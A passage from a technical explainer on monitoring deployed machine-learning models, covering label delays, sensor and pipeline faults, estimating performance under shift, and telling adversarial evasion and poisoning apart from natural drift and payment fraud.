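Cao calculates how much time a small label budget costs. When labels are scarce, any rule that decides what to label only from past labels has a worst-case delay of at least about

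log A / h + 1 / b

predictions. Here b is the share of predictions that get a label, A is larger when the team wants fewer false alarms, and h measures how far the new error rate lies above the tolerated one. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, and the second is the wait for the next label. In South Dakota, where the error rate was 27.8% and Cao tolerated 20.1%, the first term is about 820 predictions with A at one million. The second is 100 predictions if the team labels 1% of them, and 500 if it labels 0.2%.

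If a harmful change also shifts the inputs, the team can avoid most of the second delay by labelling everything as soon as the inputs shift. Cao tested this on the income data with a budget of 1%, and also artificially changed some outcomes without changing the inputs.

| What triggers extra labels | Average delay, harmful shift visible in the inputs | Average delay, harmful change with the same inputs |
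|---|---|---|
| Input shift | 1,063–2,030 predictions | 136,060 predictions, with no alarm in 153 of 500 runs |
| Past labels | 3.4–3.6 times as long, for the best of three rules | 4,906 predictions |
| Either | About the same as for input shift | 9,614 predictions |

The averages count a run without an alarm as 200,000 predictions, the length of the test. The combined rule is the safest choice for a team that doesn't know which kind of change to expect, although it took about twice as long to raise an alarm as the rule based on past labels when the change didn't affect the inputs.

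Harmless shifts can push review over the 1% budget, which applies only while the data are normal. In DC, the model became more accurate and needed no repair, but the input trigger led to requests for more than 99.7% of all labels. A team that expected to review 100 of every 10,000 predictions would have to review nearly all of them.

### A holiday peak, a change in one group, and the model's own effects

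In December, the shop's customers buy gifts, and many have never visited before. This is a real change from November but may be normal compared with previous Decembers. The labels come too late to help. If outcomes take 37 days to arrive, as in the streaming study, the shop learns on 26 January whether a prediction made on 20 December was right. The best evidence is how the model did last December. If it did badly then, a model version from an earlier holiday season may work better, as Leest and colleagues suggest for recurring drift. If this year's peak looks different from earlier ones, the reviewer should not assume the season explains it.

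A lasting change in one customer group may barely affect the average. If 10% of customers are under 25 and the model's error rate for them jumps from 15% to 40%, the overall error rate rises by only 2.5 points. A team with a tolerance of 3 points would get no alarm. Separate checks for each group would find the problem but would also cause more false alarms.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a similar case with real online comments. They trained an abuse detector on earlier comments and applied it to comments from 2017. The share of comments that attacked people's identity was 3.3 percentage points higher than in the reference data, and the share of all comments that were abusive but went undetected was 1.2 points higher. A measure of drift in the text as a whole reached 0.08, well below its alarm threshold of 0.30.

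That threshold was very high, however. Even comments from a completely different dataset, many of them written to fool such models, reached only 0.28. A lower threshold might have caught both changes. The figures show that the mix of abuse can change while the text as a whole changes little, but not how common the problem is in practice. About half of the 2017 test comments were abusive, probably far more than on most websites.

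Acting on the model's predictions can also change the data. Suppose the churn model flags 1,000 customers, 600 of whom would leave if the shop did nothing. The shop sends all 1,000 a discount, and 400 of the 600 stay. The records now show that only 200 of the flagged customers left, so the model's precision seems to have fallen from 60% to 20%. The change in behaviour is real and the records are correct, but the model is as good as before at finding customers who need a discount. A reviewer who looks only at the error rate would call the change harmful. If the team then retrains the model on these records, the model may stop flagging such customers, who will then get no discount and leave. The reviewer needs to know who received a discount, and ideally what happened to a random group of flagged customers who did not.

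## Sensor drift and pipeline faults: when the record is wrong

A data fault changes the record of customers or machines while their behavior stays the same. Either an instrument measures wrongly, like a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, or the pipeline delivers a correct measurement wrongly, such as by sending yesterday's temperature again today.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, separates these layers in a formula for a reading y at time t. In its simplest form it is:

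yₜ = Dₜ(xₜ + bₜ + nₜ)

Here x is the true quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and y is the only value the monitoring software receives. The instrument adds a bias b, which is a constant or slowly changing error, and random noise n. D stands for whatever the pipeline does to the reading on its way to the software. A healthy pipeline leaves the reading unchanged. A real change alters x, most instrument faults alter b or the size of n, and a pipeline fault alters D.

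The shop in the running example has the same layers, although it owns no sensors. The true quantity is the number of pages a customer opens. The instrument is the tracking script on the website, and the pipeline is the set of joins and tables between that script and the churn model. If a browser update blocks the script, recorded page visits fall even though customers browse as before.

### What common faults look like

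Most faults leave a typical pattern in the data, but many of these patterns also have an innocent explanation.

| Fault | Pattern in the record | Real event that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in an instrument | A sudden, lasting jump | The quantity moves to a new level |
| Sensor drift | A slow trend | A slow real trend, such as a machine wearing out |
| Growing noise | More scatter around the same average | Fast real fluctuations |
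| Stuck value | The same reading again and again | A steady quantity, if the instrument rounds |
| Saturation | Readings stop at a ceiling | The quantity exceeds the instrument's range |
| Failed join | A group of columns turns empty, zero or default in the same rows | Customers stop several activities at once |
| Stale table | Recent events are absent | A quiet week |
| Replayed values | A stretch of data repeats an earlier stretch | A regular cycle, if the data are rounded |
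| Changed lookup table | The same source value produces a different feature | Customers switch payment methods |

Faults that produce exact repeats are the easiest to recognise. Klymenko's software reports a stuck sensor after six identical readings in a row. It reports a replay when four consecutive readings each match one of the previous 256 exactly. Both rules work because noise makes exact repeats rare. But a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees may correctly show 21 for an hour, so Klymenko turns the rules off for rounded data. They would not suit counts of page visits either, since these are whole numbers and many customers open three pages every week.

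Sensor drift is much harder to recognise than a stuck sensor. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and trained a classifier to name the cause of a deviation. The classifier identified a sensor fault in all the six-hour windows with a stuck sensor, but in only 48% of those with a drifting one. These figures exclude windows in which the deviation was too small to see.

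An instrument can drift because it has changed or because its surroundings affect it. *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humidity sensor whose output shifts when the temperature rises, even though the humidity stays the same. A reviewer can look for this kind of error by checking whether it follows the temperature record, but there is no similar record to check for errors caused by ageing, contamination or wear.

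### Why the readings alone cannot settle the cause

Suppose the level reading of a tank jumps by an amount a and stays there. The pipeline is healthy, so the reading is x + b + n. There are two explanations:

- The water rose. The reading is now (x + a) + b + n.
- The instrument's bias changed. The reading is now x + (b + a) + n.

The two sums are equal and the noise has the same distribution in both cases, so any sequence of readings is equally likely under either explanation. This proves Klymenko's first proposition, that no test using only these readings can separate the two causes better than chance. A test that attributed 90% of bias jumps to the instrument would also attribute 90% of jumps of the same size in the water to the instrument.

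The second proposition extends this to slow changes by replacing a with β(t − t₀), which starts at zero at time t₀ and grows by β with each reading. The sums are still equal, so a drifting sensor and a slowly rising tank produce the same data. More readings of the same kind or a more powerful model would not help tell them apart, because the proof holds for every test.

A reviewer can still guess well from experience. If nine out of ten such jumps at a plant came from faulty sensors, guessing "data fault" would be right nine times out of ten. But the reviewer would know that rate from past investigations, and the guess would be wrong whenever the water really had risen.

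### A limit on how fast the water can move

A system's physical limits can rule out real change as the full explanation for a shift in its readings. In Klymenko's simulated tank, the pump can change the water level by at most 0.075 cm per second, and the instrument takes one reading per second with noise of 0.5 cm (one standard deviation). The pump would need at least 40 seconds to raise the level by 3 cm. If the reading rises by 3 cm in five seconds, the water can account for at most 0.375 cm of the rise, so the rest must be error. If the same rise takes a minute, it could be a real change or an error.

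Noise makes small jumps ambiguous even when they are sudden. To reduce the noise, Klymenko's software takes the median of five readings and compares it with the median from five seconds earlier. It blames the instrument if the two differ by more than about 1.6 cm, which allows 0.375 cm for the pump and 1.2 cm for noise. In the simulation, the software attributed only 24% of 1 cm bias jumps to the instrument, but 89% of 2 cm jumps and at least 97% of jumps of 2.5 cm or more. When Klymenko removed this speed check, the share of bias jumps attributed to the instrument in the main benchmark fell from 99.1% to zero.

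The speed limit does not help detect slow drift. The pump could easily cause a real change of 0.02 cm per second, so a sensor drifting at that rate stays well under the limit.

Customer behaviour has no such firm limit, since a campaign or a news story can change it overnight. But if half of all customers drop to zero page visits between two nightly runs of the pipeline, a reviewer has good reason to suspect the pipeline, because so many people rarely lose interest at once.

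### A second measurement

Reviewers can tell slow drift from a real trend if another instrument measures how fast the true level changes. In a tank, flow meters on the inlet and outlet pipes could do this. Adding up their readings gives the change in level since the start, and an error in the level sensor does not affect the sum.

Suppose the level reading rises by 0.02 cm per second, and the second instrument has noise of 0.025 cm per reading, as in Klymenko's simulation. Suppose also that the starting level is known precisely.

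| Time since the rise began | Rise in the level reading | Rise according to flow, if the water rose | Rise according to flow, if the sensor drifted | Typical error of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.4 cm | 0.4 cm | 0 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 200 seconds | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0 cm | 0.6 cm |

After 20 seconds, the difference between the two explanations is smaller than the error, so nobody could tell them apart. After 200 seconds, it is more than six times the error. The difference grows in proportion to time, while the error in the summed flow grows only with the square root of time, so any steady drift will show up if the reviewer waits long enough.

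This only works if the second instrument is correct. If a flow meter had a constant error of 0.02 cm per second, the comparison would show the same growing gap. A gap therefore shows that one of the instruments is wrong, but not which one, and the reviewer may need a third source to decide.

Agreement between sensors can also mislead. *From Signals to Remaining Useful Life* (Pană, Maican and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that combine several kinds of sensor, warns that shared surroundings can push several sensors in the same wrong direction. For example, two level sensors of the same model, mounted side by side in the sun, might drift together and appear to confirm each other.

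A mathematical model can sometimes replace the second instrument, which engineers call analytical redundancy. Yujra Rivas, Vyacheslavov and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection in Axial Deformation Sensors for Hydraulic Turbine Head-Cover Fastening Bolts*, predicted from water pressure how far a turbine's bolts should stretch, then compared the predictions with the sensor readings. When they added an artificial jump of 5 micrometres to a sensor, the gap between reading and prediction grew by only about 0.6 micrometres, because the model corrected itself with each new reading and soon followed the faulty sensor. A drift that built up to 2.5 micrometres began at reading 4,000, but the gap started to grow only around reading 8,000. The same thing can happen to a monitoring system that keeps updating its reference data, because the fault starts to look normal if faulty records enter that data.

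In the simulated oil field, Aljumaily and colleagues' classifier identified the right cause mostly through cross-checks between instruments, such as whether the flows from the four wells add up to the flow in the shared pipe. Its F1 score, averaged over the possible causes, was 0.82 with these checks and its other features, and 0.58 with the raw signals alone. At a new simulated site, the score fell to 0.15 until the researchers fitted the checks to normal data from that site.

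The most direct check on an instrument is calibration, which means measuring something whose true value is known. Hurst and colleagues studied dissolved-oxygen sensors, whose output is roughly a straight-line function of the oxygen level, so measurements at two known levels are enough to find the line. Suppose a sensor gives 2 millivolts at 0% oxygen and 52 at 100%, so each percentage point adds 0.5 millivolts. A year later it gives 2 and 42, so each point adds only 0.4. A reading of 32 millivolts would mean 60% oxygen by the old line but 75% by the new one.

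Hurst and colleagues also used past calibrations to predict how the line would move before the next calibration, which reduced the mean squared error by more than 20% on average.

### How well software names the cause

Klymenko tested these ideas on simulated data from the tank and from a heated vessel. The data contained 2,942 artificial events of 13 types, including real changes in the process, instrument faults and pipeline faults. The software detected 96.3% of them and raised 0.22 false alarms per hour, or about five a day. Using one channel (a single stream of readings), it identified the right cause for 91.2% of the detected events. Adding a second channel that measured the rate of change raised this to 99.0%.

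The remaining errors from one channel were mostly the ones that the second proposition predicts. The software detected 207 drifting sensors and gave these verdicts:

| Verdict on a drifting sensor, one channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Real change in the process | 176 |
| Undetermined | 28 |
| Instrument fault | 2 |
| Pipeline fault | 1 |

With the second channel, it correctly attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts to the instrument, or 93%.

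The overall 91.2% figure depends heavily on the mix of events. Slow drift was only one of the 13 types, while pipeline faults made up 39% of events, and the software named the right cause for nearly all of those. A plant with mostly ageing sensors would get worse results. About one in four one-channel verdicts of "real change" was wrong, almost always because a sensor had drifted. An operator who trusted such a verdict would adjust a process that was working normally.

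The 99.0% is also a best case, because the second channel in the simulation never failed.

Results were weaker on recorded signals. Klymenko added 2,040 artificial events to data from a water-circulation rig with eight sensors. The software detected 80.8% of these events and correctly attributed 84.5% of those it detected, or about two thirds of all events. It averaged 3.6 false alarms per hour per channel, so an operator watching all eight channels would get about 29 an hour, or one every two minutes. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports 3 to 4 alarms an hour at a water-treatment test plant and calls even that rate impractical.

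The results were weaker partly because the recorded signals sometimes moved faster than the limit Klymenko had set, so the software attributed 24 of 112 detected real jumps to the instrument. Someone who knows the equipment has to set this limit, because a limit that is too low makes real changes look like sensor faults and one that is too high lets sensor faults pass as real changes.

Evidence from real instrument faults is scarce, partly because somebody has to know the true values. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) uses a rare dataset that includes them. Over 36 months, researchers put known gases into a test chamber and recorded the response of 16 sensors. Because they knew which gas was present, they could separate changes in the sensors from changes in the gas. Most of the original studies that Pană and colleagues assessed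 did not measure how sensor faults affected the system. Of these studies, 16 measured it explicitly, 7 did so in part, and 71 did not.

### A failed join and a real fall in activity

The same ambiguity occurs in customer data, where it affects estimates of how well a model is doing. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers and records only whether each was active last week. In the reference data, 40% of the 1,000 inactive customers later left, as did 5% of the 9,000 active ones. The churn model flags every inactive customer.

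In the new batch, 5,500 customers appear inactive. Either 4,500 more customers have really stopped visiting, or a failed join has set the activity of half the rows to zero. The recorded feature is the same in both cases, but the model's performance is very different. The F1 score combines precision and recall as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Customers flagged | Flagged customers who leave | Leavers not flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
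|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 40% | 47% | 0.43 |
| Activity really fell | 5,500 | 2,200 | 225 | 40% | 91% | 0.56 |
| Join failed for half the rows | 5,500 | 625 | 225 | 11% | 74% | 0.20 |

The second row assumes that newly inactive customers leave as often as inactive customers did before. In the third row, most flagged customers are active but have incorrect records, so the shop would send thousands of unnecessary discounts.

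The shop does not yet know who will leave, so it has to estimate the F1 score from old outcomes. Importance weighting gives each old customer this weight:

weight = share of such customers in the new batch / share in the reference data

The weight is 55% / 10% = 5.5 for an inactive customer and 45% / 90% = 0.5 for an active one. The 400 inactive leavers now count as 2,200 and the 450 active leavers as 225. This gives an F1 score of 0.56, which is correct if activity really fell but far too high if the join failed.

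The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that customers with the same recorded features leave as often as before. A failed join breaks this assumption because the recorded zeros now include many active customers. Reviewers cannot detect the problem from the new batch without outcomes. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) explains that such data contain no information about how outcomes now depend on the features.

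Optimal transport starts from the opposite assumption. It pairs each new record with an old one, keeping the total distance between paired records as small as possible, and gives the new record the old one's outcome. Of the 5,500 new records with zero activity, 1,000 pair with old inactive customers and 4,500 have to pair with old active ones. If those active customers are typical, the flagged group contains 400 + 225 = 625 leavers, which gives an F1 score of 0.20. This score is correct if the join failed but far too low if activity really fell.

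Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, prove a limit on the error of such an estimate. If the outcome probabilities of an old record and its changed version differ by at most ε, the estimate is off by at most 2ε for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. A dirty camera lens changes an image but not what is in front of the camera, so ε is close to zero. In their tests with simulated camera faults, more than 85% of the transferred labels were correct. But in the shop example, when a customer's activity really falls, the chance of leaving rises from 5% to 40%. There ε is 0.35 and the bound allows an error of 0.70, which is almost no guarantee.

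The errors that Leest and colleagues measured in the streaming study follow this pattern. Each method was accurate only when its assumption about the cause held. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

Methods that correct sensor data automatically carry a similar risk. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) proposes a correction that makes new measurements match the distribution of reference data. This is reasonable if the sensor has aged and what it measures has stayed the same, but if what it measures has changed, the correction could remove that change from the record.

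### Evidence from the pipeline

For customer data, the pipeline itself can provide the second source of evidence. Many pipelines can record whether a join succeeded for each row, how old a stored table was when the model used it, and which version of the code produced a feature. Leest and colleagues use these records to detect six kinds of fault.

In the shop's case, if the join record shows that the join failed for half the customers, the reviewer can check the other half, whose data are still correct. If 10% of them are inactive, as before, customers have not changed and the data fault explains the whole fall. If 30% are inactive, some of the fall is probably real. This check assumes that the join fails at random. If it fails mostly for new accounts, the remaining customers will mostly have older accounts, and they may always have been more active.

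A stale table is harder to handle because it can affect every row. The reviewer can still check whether the mix of ages or countries has changed, but can't tell whether similar customers have become less active. The right verdict on the table is "data fault", but the reviewer can't determine whether there is also a real change until the pipeline delivers fresh data.

Once the team knows the fault, it can estimate the effect more accurately. Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault in old data with known outcomes, for example by deleting activity from as many rows as the join record indicates. They then apply importance weighting using only the features that the fault did not affect, so the estimate accounts for both causes. On the churn data with missing-value faults, this reduced the average error in F1 to 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting alone, 0.157 for optimal transport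 and 0.112 for assuming no change.

On a loan dataset with the same kind of fault, the combined method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.034 compared with 0.029. The main tests assumed that the team had identified every fault. In another test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates improved as the team identified more of them, but the study did not test what happens if the team identifies the wrong fault.

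### When "undetermined" is the right verdict

If a reviewer has only one stream of readings, and the readings change slowly enough that the change could be real, the evidence supports real change and a data fault equally. A reviewer who has to choose between them must guess, and the log will record the guess as a finding.

Klymenko argues that a method which confidently names a cause in such a case is guessing, but the software often does so. Its rule returns "real change" when a single channel changes slowly and settles at a new level, and "undetermined" only if the level is still moving after 240 readings. As a result, 176 of the 207 drifting sensors got the wrong verdict and only 28 got "undetermined". The rule spares operators many investigations, which makes sense if real changes are much more common than drift, but it hides the problem if drift is common.

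Whether further investigation is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake. Aljumaily and colleagues illustrate this with costs they chose themselves. If the cause is a sensor fault, sending a maintenance crew costs 1 unit, calling the security team costs 8, and asking an analyst to investigate costs 3. If the cause is an attack, the same actions cost 50, 2 and 6. When these are the only two possible causes, asking the analyst has the lowest expected cost if the chance of an attack is between about 4% and 56%. Below that range the operator should send the crew, and above it the security team. With these costs, an operator who is 90% sure that a sensor has failed still has good reason to ask the analyst first.

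In the full simulation, the average cost per case was 3.74 units when the software had to choose an action immediately. It fell to 3.18 when the software could pass cases to an analyst, and to 2.56 when it also waited six hours after the alarm before deciding. The researchers repeated the comparison with 144 combinations of costs, analyst skill and attack frequency. A policy that allowed review, with or without the wait, had the lowest average cost in 134 of them.

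The policy that asked for review at the time of the alarm sent 55% of anomalous cases to an analyst, which may be more than a small team can handle. The cost model also assigns no cost to waiting. If the hourly damage from an attack in progress exceeds about 0.4% to 0.8% of the cost of missing it altogether, deciding at once is better than waiting six hours.

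## Attacks, and faults mistaken for attacks

An attack is an anomaly that someone causes on purpose. A reviewer who suspects one can look for a motive and for signs that the attacker is reacting to the defence, which would be absent if a sensor had broken. But a skilled attacker tries to make the data look normal, so an attack may leave fewer traces than a fault.

### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary abuse

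An evasion attack uses an input designed to fool the current model, while a poisoning attack plants data to mislead the model when the team next retrains it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, uses both terms. Ordinary abuse, such as card fraud, also changes form to escape detection, but it need not be aimed at the model. A fraudster may move to a new shop because the old one closed an account, without knowing that a model was involved.

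| | Evasion | Poisoning | Ordinary abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A wrong prediction now | A worse model later | Money or access |
| Start of the harm | At once | After retraining | At once |
| Use of the data in retraining | Yes, with the correct label | No | Yes, with the correct label |

Retraining is the usual remedy when abuse takes a new form, but retraining on poisoned data completes the attack. A single record can both evade the model and poison its training data. If a fraudulent payment gets past the model and nobody reports it, the bank may later train the model to treat it as legitimate.

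The records may not show which kind of attack the reviewer faces. In the running example, the automated accounts may be an evasion attack by someone who wants the discount that the shop sends to customers who seem likely to leave. But a rival who wanted to spoil the shop's next model could create identical accounts.

### How adversarial drift differs from noise and natural change

Adversarial drift is a change that someone makes to the data on purpose to mislead the model or its retraining. Random errors, such as customers mistyping their ages, are uncoordinated, but an attacker can make a thousand records wrong in the same direction, chosen to help the attack.

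Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe three marks of adversarial drift in evasion attacks:

- Only the malicious records change. Fraudulent payments start to look different, while honest customers pay as before.
- The change depends on the model in use. If a bank's model relies mainly on the amount of a payment, fraudsters will change the amounts, and if it relies on the country, they will change the country. Christmas shopping would change in the same way whichever model the bank used.
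- The change is aimed at making the model fail. A natural change may make the model better, worse or neither.

These marks are hard to use while an alert is open, because the reviewer would need to know which records are malicious to see that only those have changed. Hostile and natural changes also overlap in time. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, attributes drift to both updates of harmless apps and evolving malware, so a reviewer may find an innocent cause that explains only part of an anomaly.

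Sethi and Kantardzic also explain why attackers can evade a common kind of monitoring. Some drift detectors count the records that a model classifies with low confidence, because a rise in that number often means the model no longer fits the data. An attacker who has learned how the model responds can submit only records that it accepts with high confidence. In the worst case, the malicious records match legitimate ones on every feature, and no retraining on those features can separate them.

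Their proposed defence keeps some of the evidence out of the attacker's reach by splitting the features between two models that can each do the job. One answers requests, and the other runs in the background without revealing its predictions. Suppose the visible model uses the amount and country of a payment, and the hidden one uses the time of day and the age of the account. A fraudster can learn from refused payments which amounts and countries to avoid, but learns nothing about the other two features. The fraudster's payments will therefore often pass the first model but fail the second.

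When the two models disagree more than usual, the software has people label some records and retrains only if the labels confirm a fall in performance. In tests with simulated attacks, the software needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average. The labels are essential because a real change can also make the models disagree. For example, if customers start shopping at night, the hidden model will flag honest payments.

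### Single poisoned records and whole false concepts

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides poisoning into two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted records, such as customer records with the wrong outcome. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker inserts a coherent group of false records with its own relation between features and outcomes.

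In the earlier shop example, 400 of 1,000 inactive customers left. If an attacker changes the records of 50 of them from "left" to "stayed", the recorded rate of leaving falls from 40% to 35%. If the attacker instead adds 1,000 inactive accounts that all appear to stay, the rate falls to 20%, and a retrained model may stop flagging real customers who are about to leave. Each added account looks normal on its own, and together they look like a new group of inactive but loyal customers.

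Korycki and Krawczyk expect the two types to affect monitoring differently. Scattered false records should not cause a drift alert, but they can slow or distort the model's adjustment to a real change. A false concept can set off an alert when nothing real has changed, so that the system adapts to the attacker's data. It can also cancel out the adjustment to a real change. In both cases the team may spend its labelling budget on planted records, even if its experts recognise every one.

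A 2020 paper argued that existing drift detectors could not tell real drift from adversarial drift, because they only measured how far new data differed from old. It introduced a detector that learns what normal data look like and gives less weight to records that seem corrupted, and compared it with five others on 12 data streams. With up to 25% of the labels changed, accuracy never fell sharply with the new detector, but often fell close to the level of guessing with the others.

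The test shows that the detector tolerates bad labels, but not that it can tell malice from accident. The researchers chose records at random and gave them random wrong labels, which is how one would simulate careless data entry. In a second test, they inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 records each. This is closer to a planned attack, but records from a small group of real new customers could look much the same. The paper's summary measure is also confusing, because the paper ranks the highest values as best even though the formula gives the share of accuracy lost, so lower values should be better.

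### What newer work has changed

More recent detectors give the reviewer more information about what has changed. *What Changed?* uses one statistic for changes in the inputs and another for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If only the inputs have changed, the second statistic is zero apart from sampling error, so each alert can be labelled with the type of change. The label helps the reviewer decide whether to retrain the model, but it doesn't show whether the change was intended as an attack. For example, a rival's offer and planted outcomes both change the relation between page visits and customers leaving.

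Some progress has come from federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. Honest participants' updates differ because their data differ, which makes poisoned updates harder to spot. *GShield* (2025) learns how much honest updates vary, then filters out updates that do not fit. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) found that one part of an update shifts both when honest participants' data differ and when the update is poisoned, so a detector based on that part would raise false alarms. Its method uses a more stable part. A server that knows who sent each update has an advantage over the shop, which sees only accounts that may all belong to one person.

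Ordinary drift alerts remain poor evidence of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) trained several models on network traffic from internet-connected devices and poisoned some or all of the training data, either by changing the labels or by adding small random errors to the features. The table shows how many alerts one widely used drift detector raised.

| Type of model and poisoning | No data poisoned | 40% poisoned | All poisoned |
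|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree, changed labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest, changed labels | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging, changed labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging, altered features | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Poisoning raised the number of alerts for one model, lowered it for another and barely affected a third. A reviewer who counted alerts would have learned little about whether an attack was under way. The study's runs have not yet been repeated, so chance may explain some of the differences.

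Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alerts coincided with poisoned records. In the run with 24 alerts, only one did. They found no matches for changed labels, even though they had changed every label in some runs, so any alert on those data should have matched. This makes the match counts hard to interpret, but Nwokoye and colleagues are right to warn that a drift alert does not prove poisoning.

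Reviewers also can't conclude much from the absence of an alert. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that commonly used detectors can miss certain patterns of drift entirely. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks can evade a malware classifier and its drift detector at the same time, although larger changes sometimes make the malware easier to notice.

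The 2020 claim therefore needs updating, but its main point still holds. Software can now provide more information about the kind of change and filter some suspicious contributions. None of these methods can establish intent from the records alone, because an attacker's accounts can behave exactly like a new group of real customers.

### Who gains from the change?

A fault benefits someone only by accident, so a reviewer can ask who profits from an anomaly. If the new accounts that open few pages also redeem most of the discounts, the shop has reason to check who registered them.

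Asking who benefits from an anomaly can mislead reviewers. A pipeline fault can give thousands of customers an undeserved discount, which they will probably use, without any attack. Real customers may also learn that people who stop browsing get offers, and browse less on purpose. They are taking advantage of the model, but most shops would change the offer rather than treat them as attackers. Some attackers, such as a rival who only wants the shop's model to get worse, gain nothing that the shop can see.

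### Does the change follow the model's decisions?

Suppose a bank's model holds payments of $1,000 or more for review. The share of payments between $900 and $999 then doubles from 3% to 6%, while the share between $1,000 and $1,099 falls from 3% to 1%. Higher prices or a holiday would be unlikely to push payments to just below the limit, so people seem to have learned where the limit is.

People who change their behaviour in response to a model's decisions may be honest. A customer who needs to pay a builder today might split the bill to avoid a delay. Researchers use the term performative drift for changes that a model's predictions cause in the data it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts this with drift from outside causes, such as an ageing population. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) gives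 as examples both the contest between attackers and detectors and recommender systems, which influence what their users watch or read. A change linked to the model's decisions could therefore be an attack, but many harmless reactions would show the same link.

Payments can appear to cluster below a limit even when nobody has reacted to it. If the monitoring software counts only completed payments and the model blocks some of those above $1,000, the blocked payments will be missing from the record. The reviewer should therefore compare attempted payments. A smooth distribution doesn't rule out an attack either, since careful attackers stay well away from the limit.

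An experiment can test whether the model's decisions are driving the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose the following steps:

1. The software divides the records into groups by the value of a feature.
2. It ignores the model and gives each group a fixed prediction, which it reverses at regular intervals.
3. It measures how the mix of records changes during each interval.
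4. A statistical test checks whether these changes depend on which prediction a group received. Outside events should not follow the software's timetable, so a dependence suggests that the predictions are influencing the data.

The researchers added simulated reactions to existing datasets. On loan and water-quality data, the method detected all but the weakest reactions almost every time. On card payments, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent, it failed in every setting. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of the runs without a reaction. The main practical obstacle is that the software must give some wrong answers on purpose. A bank would have to let through payments it believed to be fraudulent and block honest ones. A positive result would still not show that the people who reacted meant harm.

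### Does the change move after a countermeasure?

Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker may try another route when the security team blocks an account. European payment fraud is a large-scale example. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, usually with two proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that this remains effective against the fraud it was designed for. However, newer kinds of fraud often target exempt payments or persuade the real customer to authenticate the payment.

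Honest customers may also dislike the extra check that a countermeasure adds and pay another way, which creates a new anomaly. A short-lived anomaly may end by itself just after the team acts, so the countermeasure seems to have worked. Intermittent faults are especially misleading, because they can stop and return several times while a team tries one remedy after another.

The team can reduce this confusion by applying the countermeasure to a random half of the accounts at first. If the anomaly shrinks equally in both halves, the countermeasure probably did not cause the drop, unless an attacker noticed it and stopped targeting both halves. If the anomaly shrinks in one half and grows in the other, someone may be moving between accounts. If it changes in neither half, a fault becomes more likely, but an attacker may not have noticed the countermeasure yet or may be running a program that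 never adapts.

### A genuine customer who has been deceived

A reviewer can ask all of these questions and still miss some frauds. Suppose a caller claims to work for a bank's security team and persuades a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. The customer uses her own phone, enters the right password and confirms the payment. Every recorded value is correct. The payment is unusual for her, but so are some legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a house.

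This is now a major form of payment fraud. The EBA puts total payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Credit transfers, in which the payer instructs a bank to send money, accounted for €2.2 billion of losses. Customers bore about 85% of that, mainly because scams had tricked them into making the payments. In their full report, the EBA and the European Central Bank attribute more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers to manipulation of the payer.

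Authentication is weak evidence that such a payment is safe, because it can confirm who is paying but not whether that person is being deceived (Payment Expert, 2025). Payment Expert also reports that about 77% of credit transfers by value had strong authentication, and that their fraud rate can be higher than that of the rest. The report suggests this is because banks apply authentication more consistently to large or risky payments, which would have a higher fraud rate anyway.

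Asking the customer may not help either, because she will honestly say that she made the payment and, if asked why, may repeat a story the fraudster gave her. Stopping every unusual transfer would be hard to justify, because fraud makes up only about €2 of every €100,000 paid by all methods.

If a reviewer discovers that a fraudster tricked a customer into making a payment, "attack" is the right verdict, even though the target was the customer and the data are accurate. The payment should be labelled "fraud" in the training data. If the bank instead records it as legitimate because the customer confirmed it, the next model will learn that such payments are safe. The wrong label then acts like a poisoned label, although the fraudster wanted only the money. Attackers can do the same damage deliberately by submitting false verdicts through feedback channels.

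### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

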